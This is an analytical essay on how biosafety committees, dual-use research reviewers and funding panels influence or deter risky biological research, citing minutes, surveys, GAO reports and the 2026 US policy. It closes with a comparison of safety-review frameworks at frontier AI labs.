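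The next step is the risk assessment. Biologists sort disease-causing organisms into four risk groups, mainly by how seriously they harm people, how easily they spread and whether treatments exist. The assessment starts from the risk group, then takes account of any genetic changes and the procedures staff will use, since some make infection more likely. The result is a containment level, which describes the laboratory's ventilation, safety equipment, protective clothing and working practices.

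Risk groups and containment levels both run from 1 to 4, but they don't always match. NIH's draft policy says that laboratories often handle a group 3 organism at level 3, but that the right level may be lower or higher depending on the experiment. Choosing a level therefore takes judgement, so an adviser can change the outcome.

The committee then votes. Under Arizona State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Policies and Procedures Manual* (2022), it can approve the project, approve it with one or two minor conditions, postpone a decision or withhold approval. The approval letter sets the containment level and any special precautions. Approval lasts three years for most projects. Arizona State inspects laboratories at levels 2 and 3 every year, and George Mason audits those at level 2 or above within a year of approval.

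These inspections give biosafety committees better information about approved work than most ethics committees have. Before the April meeting recorded in the University of Hawaii's *IBC minutes* (2026), members received 23 inspection reports, and safety staff were still working with researchers whose training or facilities had fallen short. The officer also reported two cases of research going on without an approval letter. The university didn't have to report either case to the NIH. Under the draft policy, institutions would have to report any failure to obtain approval for work the policy covers. The two cases may have been oversights, but they show that a committee can't assume it hears about every project before the work starts.

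### The officer's work before the meeting

At George Mason, a researcher must submit her project at least 15 business days before the committee's monthly meeting. The officer reads it and enters comments in an online system, which the researcher must answer at least two weeks before the meeting. The officer also determines the containment level and evaluates the risks. The submission goes to the committee only after the officer clears it, and members can add comments before they meet and vote.

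By the time the committee reviews a project, the researcher may have already accepted a higher containment level, moved the work to another room or dropped a procedure, leaving the committee little to correct. The biosafety officer usually approves level 1 work alone, without a committee vote. This takes about a week, while full review typically takes four, so researchers have a reason to keep their projects at level 1 if they can.

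The University of Alabama's review has more stages. An administrator first checks that the paperwork and training records are complete and that committee members who aren't scientists will understand the summary. The officer then assesses the risks, the facilities and the staff's experience, and identifies any extra safeguards. A "Prep Committee" then looks for problems and warns the researcher about questions the full committee may ask. The full committee assigns the containment level on the officer's advice. Arizona State's committee also makes the final decision on containment, but the officer must review every project before anyone can approve it.

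Most of this is pre-review, because the researcher has already submitted something. Officers also advise researchers before they submit anything. Arizona State expects researchers to consult safety staff about risk assessment, and its officer helps them write a safety manual for their laboratory. George Mason's officers answer questions from people who are still filling in the form.

A published procedure shows that a university offers advice, but not that the advice changes any experiments. Pre-review by the British ethics officers made little measurable difference, partly because applicants couldn't correct a form after submitting it. Researchers at George Mason and Alabama can make corrections before the committee meets, so the advice has a better chance of working there, though nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

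The biosafety officer also has more power than most people who advise on ethics applications. At Arizona State, the officer votes on the committee and can suspend work that immediately threatens someone's safety. When a researcher there takes the officer's advice, it is very hard to tell whether she does so out of respect for the officer's knowledge or fear of the officer's authority. That authority could also discourage researchers from asking for advice. The officer has to report violations to the committee, so a researcher who has already started an unregistered experiment has a reason to keep quiet.

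At the NIH's own laboratories, the biosafety officer can give preliminary approval even to work with pathogens before the committee decides. The first item of new business in the committee's April minutes (NIH, 2026) is a list of the officer's preliminary approvals since the March meeting, including ten registrations for pathogens.

### When containment ends a project

Suppose a biologist plans an experiment at level 2, but the officer concludes it needs level 3. Alabama's committee assigns only levels 1 and 2, so a biologist there would presumably have to find a laboratory elsewhere, switch to a less dangerous organism or give up. At a university with a level 3 laboratory, she might still have to wait for space and retrain her staff.

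Under the earlier formula for deciding whether to apply, the researcher could drop a project even if her chance of approval were close to 100%. She will drop it if it is worth 50 weeks of work to her and the extra containment would take 60. If the officer warned her before she submitted anything, the committee may have no record that the project existed.

This is a good result if the experiment really needed level 3. If level 2 would have been safe enough and the work was worth doing, it is over-deterrence. The current American rules make excessive caution harder to correct than excessive leniency. According to the NIH's comparison of the current and proposed rules, a committee can require stricter containment on its own but needs the NIH's approval to lower the level for any project.

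The draft policy would let committees lower containment for risk group 2 organisms without NIH approval. For groups 3 and 4, the NIH would still have to approve the first request. If the NIH adopts this change, the looser rule will make deterrence easier to detect. A jump in requests to lower containment for group 2 organisms would suggest that the need for NIH approval had been discouraging researchers from applying.

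Minutes occasionally show a stalled project. In UMBC's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes from Quarterly Meeting* (2025), a staff member told the Maryland university's committee in July that all the projects from April had won approval except one, which was waiting on a facilities requirement. A three-month delay matters more to a student than to a laboratory with a five-year grant, and the minutes don't show which of these ran the project.

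Main Line Health's *IBC Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe a more serious case at an American hospital group. The committee was frustrated by repeated rounds of review without progress, and members thought a recently arrived researcher wasn't engaging with their comments. They decided not to look at the researcher's projects again until every requested revision was complete, asked a senior official to intervene, and discussed bringing in virologists to help. The researcher still had no approved projects, yet this case would not appear in a count of refusals. The delay may have done less harm than it seems, because the researcher had not yet hired any laboratory staff.

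Many conditions are much smaller. Southern Research's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes for February 26 2026* (2026) list the committee's points beside the researcher's answers. The committee asked whether staff should kill animals, as well as dose them, inside a biosafety cabinet (a ventilated enclosure). The researcher added that they would. The committee also asked whether the form should include cleaning products, and the researcher declined, explaining that these were ordinary supplies. A third point led the researcher to remove a client's name. Of the two changes, only the one about the cabinet could make anyone safer, and only if staff follow it. The exchange over cleaning products shows that a researcher can turn down a committee's suggestion.

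### What surveys have measured

I know of no published study that counts approvals, requested changes and refusals across biosafety committees, as Decullier and colleagues did for French ethics committees. The overall refusal rate of biosafety committees is therefore unknown. It is probably low, but I infer this from the procedure, which usually lets a committee ask for more containment instead of refusing.

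The surveys mostly cover staffing and organization. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a national survey of American institutions, found that 57% had at least one full-time employee supporting the biosafety committee, compared with 85% for medical ethics committees and 86% for animal research committees. But 83% had at least one full-time employee in the biosafety programme, and in most institutions the officer worked in a different unit from the committee. More people are therefore available to inspect laboratories and advise researchers than to run the committee. This fits the idea that much of the influence comes from the officer, but staffing figures don't show whether researchers follow the officer's advice.

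Most of the committees in that survey also review hazards that the NIH's guidelines don't cover. A biosafety committee that reviews more projects than it must, with fewer staff than its institution's other committees, might well cause delays. Testing this would require comparing the committees' waiting times.

In spring 2024, 541 biosafety and biosecurity professionals, about half of those invited, answered a survey. Among Americans who gave the size of their institution's team, 22% worked at institutions with one specialist or none, and 35% at institutions with five or more. The survey went to individuals, so large teams may be counted more than once. People in the largest teams rated their institution's channels for reporting violations at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 at institutions with a single specialist. These ratings are people's opinions of their own workplaces, and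 such channels help only after something has gone wrong. The results don't show how often an officer's early advice changes an experiment.

Older evidence has the same gap. GAO's *Role of Biosafety Committees* drew on a questionnaire that congressional investigators sent to the chair of every biosafety committee in 1987. It found that members came from a wider range of scientific fields than when the committees began. That might improve the committees' advice, but the finding doesn't show whether it did.

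### Missing minutes and public ones

The harshest assessment came in 2004 from the Sunshine Project, a group that opposed biological weapons. It asked committees across the United States for their minutes and concluded that many of them barely functioned. According to the UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*, the survey covered 439 committees at universities, institutes and companies, and fewer than 5% provided what the group considered adequate public oversight.

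Failing to send minutes is weak evidence about what a committee does, since a lawyer might tell an active committee to withhold them, and a committee that never questions a project might still keep good records. GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), a reposted press article, reports that the project's Edward Hammond judged 218 college and university committees by how they responded to his request. The committees and the NIH replied that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines. The NIH investigated the complaints and sent committees two memoranda in 2004. Patterson's *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (2004), a memo from that year, followed a series of questions about how to prepare minutes and who could see them.

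Misunderstanding could explain poor record-keeping, but it hardly excuses a committee that never met. The problems also seem to have persisted. CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, the announcement of a talk at a Stanford University research centre, describes survey data from hundreds of institutions over four or five years and refers to "serious ongoing problems".

If some committees really were idle, researchers at those institutions had little reason to fear a vote. Nobody seems to have asked them whether they still followed the officer's advice. Their answers would help to show how far following that advice depends on the committee's power to refuse.

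Outsiders no longer have to request recent minutes, because the NIH's posting rule took effect in June 2025. Minutes of earlier meetings remain available on request, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *IBC Meeting Minutes*. Hundreds of committees should now have more than a year of public records, but I have found no published analysis of them. The minutes from Hawaii, Maryland and elsewhere are single examples that can't show what is typical.

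The draft policy would require a standard format, which would make the records easier to compare. But it would also let a single member or a small group approve several kinds of low-risk work on the committee's behalf. The full committee would then vote on a riskier set of projects, and its refusal rate could rise without any change in its standards. Anyone counting decisions would need to include the delegated ones.

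George Mason's online system records both the officer's comments and the researcher's answers, so it could show some of the early advice that minutes leave out. With the university's permission, someone could compare each project as first submitted with the version that reached the committee, and count how often the containment level, the room or the procedures changed. Inspection reports could then show whether the laboratory followed the new version. Learning about projects that ended after a conversation with the officer would require asking the officers and the researchers.

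## Review of dual-use research by funders, journals and advisory committees

Nature Publishing Group journals received 74,000 biology papers between 2005 and 2008. The publisher identified 28 of them as possible dual-use research and rejected none for that reason. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collects this figure and similar ones from other journals and funders. A medical ethics committee that refuses 4% of drug trials is strict by comparison.

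Dual-use reviewers, unlike biosafety committees, worry mainly about what someone could do with the results. Most of their screening began after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001. In 2003 a group of 32 journal editors agreed to change or reject papers if the potential harm of publishing them outweighed the benefit to society. Two years later the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and two public funders started checking grant applications for the risk of misuse.

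| Who screened | Period | Screened | Flagged | Stopped over possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature Publishing Group | 2005–08 | 74,000 papers | 28 | 0 |
| American Society for Microbiology | from 2003 | 16,000 papers | 3 | – |
| Wellcome Trust | to end of 2006 | – | 3 applications | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | – | 2 applications | 0 |
| NIH, research it funded elsewhere | early 2012 | 381 projects | 10 | – |
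| NIH, its own laboratories | early 2012 | 404 projects | 0 | – |

A dash marks a missing figure. The NIH counts include only projects that used especially dangerous pathogens or toxins, which helps to explain why NIH flagged as many as 2.6% of the projects outside its own laboratories. It flagged none of the 404 projects inside them. NIH's scientists may do less risky work, their colleagues may review their projects more leniently, or someone may have talked them out of risky ideas before those ideas became projects.

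Sources disagree about how many papers security screening affected at the American Society for Microbiology's journals. Rappert reports that the journals sent three papers for extra security review. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* cites a count in which authors modified four papers and two others went unpublished. Even on the higher count, screening affected fewer than one paper in 2,500.

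The society didn't publish the two papers because their authors were unwilling to give full details of their methods, and it holds that a paper nobody can repeat undermines science. In both cases the authors were more cautious than the journals, though someone who saw only the totals would probably assume the opposite.

The two later applications to the Wellcome Trust show that a flag is weak evidence of influence. The trust rejected both on scientific merit, so they would presumably have failed without any security check.

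Journals also see a project only after the experiment is over. They can refuse to publish the results, but they can affect the experiment only if scientists expect trouble publishing. Some authors seek advice before they publish. In 2013 a team that had found a new type of botulinum toxin, for which no effective treatment existed, consulted several federal agencies. It then got a journal to agree to publish the discovery but leave out the genetic sequence until someone had developed an antitoxin. This early advice had a visible result, but a count of rejected papers would not include it.

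The best-known attempt to restrict publication of dual-use research failed. In late 2011 two teams submitted papers on avian flu to *Science* and *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee that advises the American government, recommended leaving out some details. It reversed this advice in March 2012, citing new information, though for one of the papers the vote was only 12 to 6. One member complained that the board had focused more on finding a way out of a difficult situation than on weighing risks and benefits. Both papers were published, but the dispute led forty flu researchers to begin a moratorium that lasted a year, and the government to issue its first policy on reviewing such research that same March. The board may therefore have helped to delay a good deal of other work, although it stopped neither paper.

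### Changes that scientists made themselves

Scientists seem to hold back work far more often than journals or funders stop it. In 2007 the National Research Council and the AAAS, a large American scientific society, emailed 10,000 of the society's life scientists to ask whether they had changed how they did research out of concern that someone might misuse it for bioterrorism. Of the 1,744 who answered this question, 260 (15%) had made at least one change.

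| Change | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Limited conversations about the research | 156 |
| Declined to work with particular people | 72 |
| Decided against a specific project or experiment | 69 |
| Decided against seeking funding for a project | 58 |
| Left an area of research altogether | 49 |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 |
| Modified a paper | 38 |
| Decided against presenting research at a conference | 31 |
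| Decided against submitting a paper | 24 |

Respondents could report more than one change, so the 58 who didn't seek funding and the 69 who dropped a project may overlap. Among respondents who said their work had dual-use potential, 38% had changed something, compared with 11% of the rest.

At a biosecurity meeting in Budapest in 2008, 59 participants guessed how many American life scientists had taken such steps. Forty-three guessed fewer than ten and only one guessed more than 250, but the survey alone had found 260. These specialists had apparently assumed that there were few or no cases because none were visible.

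The contrast with the journals is smaller than it looks, because the survey counted people while the journals counted papers. If each of the 1,744 respondents had written 20 papers in the years they had in mind, and each of the 38 who modified a paper did so once, about one paper in 900 would have been modified. That is still about four times the rate at the American Society for Microbiology, which was one in 4,000, but the comparison depends on the assumed 20 papers per respondent.

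Only 15.7% of the scientists emailed completed the questionnaire. If none of the others had changed anything, the share of all those emailed who made a change would be 2.6% rather than 15%, and the share who dropped a project would be 0.7% rather than 4%. Some evidence suggests that the respondents weren't typical. A quarter of them said they had worked with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the American government regulates most strictly, but the National Academies estimate that fewer than 10% of the country's life scientists could legally have been doing so at the time. Some respondents may have done this work before registration became compulsory, or misunderstood the term. But scientists who work with dangerous organisms were probably also more interested in a survey about bioterrorism.

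For the claim about review boards, the wording of the question matters even more than the response rate. The question asked about fear of misuse and didn't mention boards. A biologist who dropped a project because she feared a terrorist could use her results should therefore have answered yes, while one who dropped a project only because she expected a committee to object should have answered no.

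American scientists also faced little dual-use review in 2007. The government's advisory board had only just proposed a review system, and the first federal policy came five years later. Journals had rules, but only 16% of respondents thought that any journal in their field asked reviewers to look for dual-use potential, so most were unlikely to anticipate that check. Researchers probably dropped most of the 69 projects because of their own consciences or conversations with colleagues. That weakens the case for assuming that boards deter every dangerous experiment that nobody proposes.

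Fear of regulation may have ended other projects that the survey missed. The National Academies cite an earlier survey by Fischer, who asked scientists about the new rules on select agents. All 28 respondents had given up at least one project because of the rules, and all knew colleagues who had done the same. In the 2007 survey, only 24% of those who had worked with select agents reported any change. The two results don't really conflict, since one survey asked about rules and the other about terrorism. But Fischer's sample was very small, and scientists who had lost a project had the most reason to reply.

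Not all the changes reported in the 2007 survey were improvements. Some respondents added comments hostile to foreign students and researchers, which the committee in charge of the survey found disturbing. The 72 who declined to work with someone could include a professor who turned away a capable student because of her nationality, and the survey can't distinguish him from one who had a specific, well-founded suspicion.

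The National Academies mention one case in which scientists withdrew a proposal to NIH after peer reviewers raised dual-use concerns, and reportedly never pursued the study. This would be enough to support the weaker claim that reviewers' comments sometimes end a project without a refusal, though it is a second-hand account of a single proposal.

### Rappert's explanation

Rappert thinks reviewers find almost nothing because of how they define the problem and whom they rely on to spot it. This explanation for the low counts has little to do with deterrence. If he is right, researchers are submitting dangerous projects and reviewers are passing them.

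Part of his argument is that journals and funders judge one paper or proposal at a time, although knowledge builds up over many. Whenever a reviewer worries about a paper, someone can reply that earlier publications already pointed the same way, so this one adds little danger. That may be correct each time even if the whole series adds a great deal of danger. For instance, two 2005 papers on the 1918 flu virus came at the end of a long line of research. Funders could have asked years earlier whether to support that research at all, but by 2005 the only question left was whether to print the results.

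Rappert also doubts that the right people are screening projects. Most systems ask the scientist in charge whether her own project is of concern. Many scientists know little about how others could misuse their work, and all of them have an interest in answering no. The 2007 survey supports him. It listed seven kinds of experiment that the federal advisory board thought might need special review. Of the 82 scientists who said they were doing one of these, 30% didn't regard their research as dual-use. Some of them may have been right, because the board didn't mean that every experiment on the list was dangerous. But if the system relies on self-reporting, these projects would never reach a reviewer.

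Even when reviewers see a project, the way they weigh its risks and benefits favours approval. Rappert points out that they usually take the benefits of research for granted but want evidence of the risks. They have no agreed method for estimating those risks, and few know what terrorists want or could do. Writing in 2014, he could find no civilian review since 2003 whose final judgement was that a project's risks outweighed its benefits.

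The growth of biodefence research after 2001 supports his argument. The American government spent billions of dollars on work with dangerous pathogens, so reviewers should have seen many more worrying proposals, yet the number they flagged hardly changed. Anyone who attributes the low numbers to deterrence has to explain why scientists would take money for this research and then avoid the parts that might alarm a reviewer. That is possible, but it needs evidence.

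Another explanation is that very little biology is dangerous. Most of the 74,000 papers must have been about topics like plant growth or cell division, so 28 may be roughly the right number. Security specialists could check by reading a random sample of the papers or proposals that reviewers had passed, without relying on the scientists' own descriptions. If they found many that deserved a flag, Rappert would be right. If they found almost none, either the danger is rare or scientists are keeping it out of their submissions, and only the scientists could say which.

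### German committees that can only advise

Germany's system is mainly advisory. Its main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy, the Leopoldina, have encouraged universities and institutes to set up committees for "security-relevant research", a term that covers dual-use research in every field. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, count at least 122 such committees or similar bodies, serving more than 300 institutions. A scientist should ask for advice if her project carries significant risks, but she normally makes the final decision herself.

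Four surveys found at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, and committees gave a wholly negative opinion in nine of them (7%). For 2022 and 2023, eleven committees reported at least 30 cases. They cleared at least seven projects, attached conditions to eleven and advised entirely against two. They also advised against parts of two projects, which may be among the eleven given conditions. The outcomes of the rest are unclear.

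As conditions, committees asked scientists to bring risky results back for another assessment before publishing them, to publish less than they had planned, or to leave out certain experiments. In at least one case, a committee recommended a higher level of biological safety than the state authority had required. The law didn't require the scientist to follow that advice. If she did, this may be the closest example in these records to advice that works without the threat of refusal.

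The negative opinions have limited relevance to dangerous biology, because both of those from 2022–23 concerned military links. One committee considered an energy project to be an arms collaboration, and another objected to Chinese partners known to work with the Chinese military. Most American dual-use review would not have covered an energy project, so comparing the 7% with refusal rates elsewhere would be misleading.

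The advice can also carry more power than it seems to. At Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large national laboratory, scientists must consult the committee about security-relevant projects, and the office that handles outside funding helps make sure they do. The committee opposed an energy project with a foreign military partner, perhaps the same project as in the survey, and passed its opinion to the laboratory's executive board, which makes the final decision. A scientist at Jülich may take the committee's advice because she thinks the board will back it, just as an applicant to a medical ethics committee listens to its staff.

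The system's weak point is the committees' low visibility. The people responsible for the subject at each institution estimated their committee's visibility at less than 50% on average, and a quarter of them put it below 30%. These are guesses, and the people making them have some reason to guess low because they would like more resources. But the small number of cases is consistent with low visibility. The 124 cases amount to about one per committee over eight years, and in the latest survey only 11 of the 59 committees at the institutions that replied reported a case.

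A committee that few scientists know about can't deter many of them. It can influence those who come to it, but they are probably an unusual group. A scientist who asks for an optional opinion is likely to be conscientious, unsure, or in need of a document for her funder. Someone who expects a negative opinion has good reason to stay away. We therefore can't infer from the 7% how a German committee would judge the projects it never sees.

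The published totals don't settle whether advice works without the power to refuse, because they count opinions and not what scientists did with them. With only nine wholly negative opinions, someone could simply ask what happened to each project. If most of the scientists went ahead regardless, fear of refusal is probably what gives advice its force elsewhere. If most stopped, it would be worth comparing places like Jülich, where an executive board decides, with universities where nobody does. (Only about half of the contact people answered the latest survey, so there are probably more cases than nine to follow up.)

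### The American panel and the filter in front of it

Under a 2017 US policy, a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, reviewed the riskiest proposals before the department could fund them. They involved creating, transferring or using pathogens that could cause a pandemic and that scientists had made more contagious or deadly. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page by the office that coordinated the panel, describes all four projects that reached the panel.

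Two of the projects dated from 2013 and already had NIH funding when the government paused certain experiments in October 2014. The scientists meanwhile used the money for other research. NIH referred both projects to the panel in 2018. The panel accepted them but recommended changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, and NIH made these changes terms of the awards. The paused experiments received funding in 2019, more than four years after the pause began.

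The panel received the other two projects in 2019 and 2024 and found the work on enhanced pathogens in each unacceptable as proposed. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project but did not fund any of the 2024 project. The panel therefore objected to half of the projects it reviewed, a far higher share than any medical ethics committee did in the earlier counts.

Steps taken before the panel met explain much of this. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by investigators who work for Congress, describes them. The scientist's institution must first approve the research, and NIH officials say they wouldn't fund a project it had turned down. Peer reviewers at NIH then assess the proposal and may recommend against funding it if the research could endanger the public. If NIH's infectious-disease institute is still interested in a proposal involving potential pandemic pathogens, a committee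 there decides whether the panel needs to review it. The committee also tells the scientists their options, which are to go ahead with the panel's review, modify or remove the work that requires it, or submit a new proposal.

Researchers who have watched two earlier projects wait for years may be tempted to remove the risky work from a proposal. A proposal that changes at this stage never appears in the panel's record, so the panel sees only those from researchers who wouldn't or couldn't give up the risky part. This is the reverse of the selection effect in the earlier discussion of refusal rates, because the easier cases drop out and the panel is left with a handful of the hardest.

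Suppose the institute's committee looked at 20 proposals and sent four to the panel. If the researchers behind the other 16 had all removed the dangerous work, review would have kept it out of 18 projects, counting the two the panel objected to. If the committee had instead wrongly decided that the 16 didn't need the panel, review would have kept it out of only two. The panel's record would be the same in both cases, and the figures needed to judge which is closer to the truth aren't public.

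GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that agencies had to refer research "reasonably anticipated" to involve enhanced pathogens, but that the Department of Health and Human Services had never set a standard for what that phrase meant. Officials could interpret it differently, so the department couldn't be sure that its review panel was seeing every project it should. GAO's recommendation to set a standard was still open in March 2025.

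NIH officials told GAO that from late 2017 to mid-2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 projects and proposals a year that used agents on the government's dual-use list. Few of these would have qualified for the panel's review, which covered a narrower kind of experiment, though not only experiments with listed agents. Still, four referrals in those years is a small number by comparison.

Other agencies in the department refuse even fewer projects. ASPR also funds research, but its guidance rules out all gain-of-function work, so applicants who read it have no reason to propose any. The committees that review the agencies' own laboratories withhold approval until the scientist has dealt with every concern, so a scientist whose project might have been refused spends longer revising it instead. Food and Drug Administration officials said the agency had never denied funding or approval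 to a pathogen project because of the risk. GAO described these procedures but didn't check how well the agencies follow them.

In its January 2026 report, GAO recommended that the department publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the total number of projects. The agencies already collect much of this information. In December 2024 they reported their dual-use projects and the safeguards for each to the White House. Officials at two agencies favoured publishing more, including the number of projects that were not funded because of risk. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation, but promised to be open in future.

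Publishing those figures would at least give outsiders a denominator. To measure early influence, agencies would also have to count the proposals that scientists changed or withdrew after the institute's committee had explained their options. NIH presumably has these proposals on file, since the scientists had already submitted something. They would be much easier to find than projects that ended after a telephone call.

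### A condition that nobody enforced

One of the best-documented American cases of early negotiation never came before the panel. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, had an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses and passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In May 2016, NIH staff wrote that some of the planned work seemed to fall under the 2014 pause. According to letters that later became public, EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, replied that it didn't, and offered to have the scientists stop and tell NIH if an altered virus grew better than the original by more than a set amount.

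NIH agreed in July 2016 and made this limit a written condition of the grant, largely in terms that the grantee had suggested. The scientists kept their project, and nobody had refused anything. NIH later decided that the work didn't need to go to the department's panel.

In October 2021 Lawrence Tabak, a senior NIH official, told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result immediately, as its grant required. EcoHealth answered that it had included the data in a report in April 2018. Its next report was due in September 2019, but NIH didn't receive it until August 2021. In January 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that NIH had given EcoHealth little guidance on the reporting condition and had not followed up on the missing report for nearly two years. The department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years in January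 2025. NIH has said that the viruses in the study were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic.

A comparison of the plan before and after the letters would show a clear success for early advice, because the grant had gained a strict safety condition. But the condition depended on the grantee to notice a result, judge that it had crossed the limit and report it, and on NIH to read the report. If both sides are casual about these steps, adding such a condition to the document does little to change the experiment. The failure doesn't show that early advice is worse than a formal decision, because the changes that the panel required in 2018 also became terms of an award that someone had to check. Refusing funds outright needs less supervision, which is an advantage when the danger is great.

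### The policy of July 2026

In May 2025 the US president ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until there was a new policy, and NIH did so in June. The new policy is the funding ban of July 28, 2026. It replaces the earlier federal policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

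Once there is a single national review body, an agency will no longer depend only on its own department's panel. ASPR says a federally funded research centre will run the new body, to protect its independence. FASEB's *Washington Update*, from a federation of American biology societies, reports that the government had 90 days to establish the body and agencies had 120 days to publish their guidance. Those periods ended in late October and late November. In early December ASPR had still posted no reviews and promised further details "at a later date".

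The U.S. Government describes the policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. However, SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives the views of two American specialists. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, sees it as an attempt to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

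Vague rules could well discourage more research than the government intends. The policy applies to all pathogens, where earlier rules dealt with listed pathogens or those that might cause a pandemic. A scientist who attests that her project falls outside the definition risks penalties if she is wrong. If she says it might fall inside, she faces a long review, by a body with no track record, that could end in a ban. She could also study something else, and no form would record the project she didn't propose. That may be the easiest choice for a young scientist with no attachment to a particular organism.

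So far the evidence for such an effect consists of predictions, some from people whose own field would lose money. The 2025 suspension provides firmer evidence. According to 虎嗅网, it halted 40 projects, about half of them connected with tuberculosis, and continues until agencies have their guidance in place. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. They also say that some of the halted work was on antibodies and had no direct connection with the pathogen.

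The government halted these 40 projects after they had begun, so they count as stopped rather than deterred. They are still unusually useful for estimating how often a cautious rule catches harmless work, because they have names and written plans, unlike the studies that scientists recall in surveys. If the new body examines them and clears most of the tuberculosis work, scientists who avoided similar topics in the meantime were probably avoiding acceptable research too.

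Whether that would be over-deterrence depends partly on how valuable the research is, and specialists disagree about its value. Seven of the eight experts who spoke to GAO said that gain-of-function research of concern had improved knowledge of pathogens. They split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. An expert who thinks the experiments have no practical use is unlikely to object if researchers stop proposing them, but that argument wouldn't apply to an antibody study that the rule caught by accident.

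The new policy's audits of these attestations may also make it possible to test Rappert's explanation. If auditors often find that a scientist has overlooked a danger, the old figures were low partly because the wrong people were checking. If they seldom do, scientists may judge their projects well, or they may have already redesigned them. Comparing proposals from the same laboratories before and after July 2026 would help to distinguish the two possibilities, especially if the laboratories could report which experiments they had left out.

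## How safety review works inside frontier AI labs

At a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable general AI models, employees do most of the safety reviewing and follow rules written by their own company. A university's biosafety committee, by contrast, has outside members and follows rules written by a federal agency. Each of the three labs compared here publishes its rules as a safety framework, which describes the model capabilities that call for safeguards and who decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Lawmakers have started to build on these frameworks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, traces parts of California, New York and European Union law to them. OpenAI now keeps a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties.

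A university board normally reviews a plan, but formal review at an AI lab mostly concerns a model that already exists. By then the company has paid for most of the training. Reviewers who object can delay the launch or ask for more safeguards, but they can no longer ask for a different experiment, as a medical ethics committee can. To change what a lab builds, reviewers have to get involved earlier.

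### From a capability threshold to a launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses very large harms, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In the biological and chemical category, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

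At OpenAI, staff test the model and report on its capabilities and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards the model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and since 2024 it has had the authority to delay launches over safety concerns, as Peters reported in The Verge.

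Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved away from thresholds. In its first policy, it promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast the field moved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is built around a public list of safety goals and a series of Risk Reports. When the company introduced these reports, it said it would publish one every three to six months.

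A report written on a schedule rather than in response to a proposal may never produce anything that an outsider could count as a refusal. In August 2026 Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). An ethics committee would call this approval with conditions, but here the company set the conditions itself.

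Outsiders have a larger formal role at Anthropic than at the other two labs. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Since April 2026, the trust has had the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of changes to the policy. A critical external review could embarrass the company, but these powers don't let the trust stop a launch.

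Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is closer to OpenAI's approach. The company sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections, and tests whether its models are approaching those levels. Under the 2025 version, internal safety and compliance councils approved the response. Version 3.1 added a section on governance, but the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and objects that the framework still depends on internal judgement.

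| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | A model may have reached a High or Critical threshold | A regular schedule | Tests suggest that a model is near a capability level |
| Who prepares the evidence | Employees | Employees | Employees |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | External reviewers, in some cases | Internal specialists |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy that applied until February 2026 | Internal councils, under the 2025 version |
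| Who can overrule | The board of directors | The board of directors | Google's management |
| What is published | Test results and a summary of safeguards | Risk Reports, with redactions | Test results and a summary of safeguards |

The second row, which is the same for all three companies, may matter most. A medical ethics committee also relies on the applicant's own account of the study, but it can compare a drug trial with hundreds of similar ones. Nobody has much experience with a model more capable than any before it. If the employees who test it don't try hard enough to bring out a dangerous skill, the advisers may never learn that the model has it.

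### Where early advice could change a model

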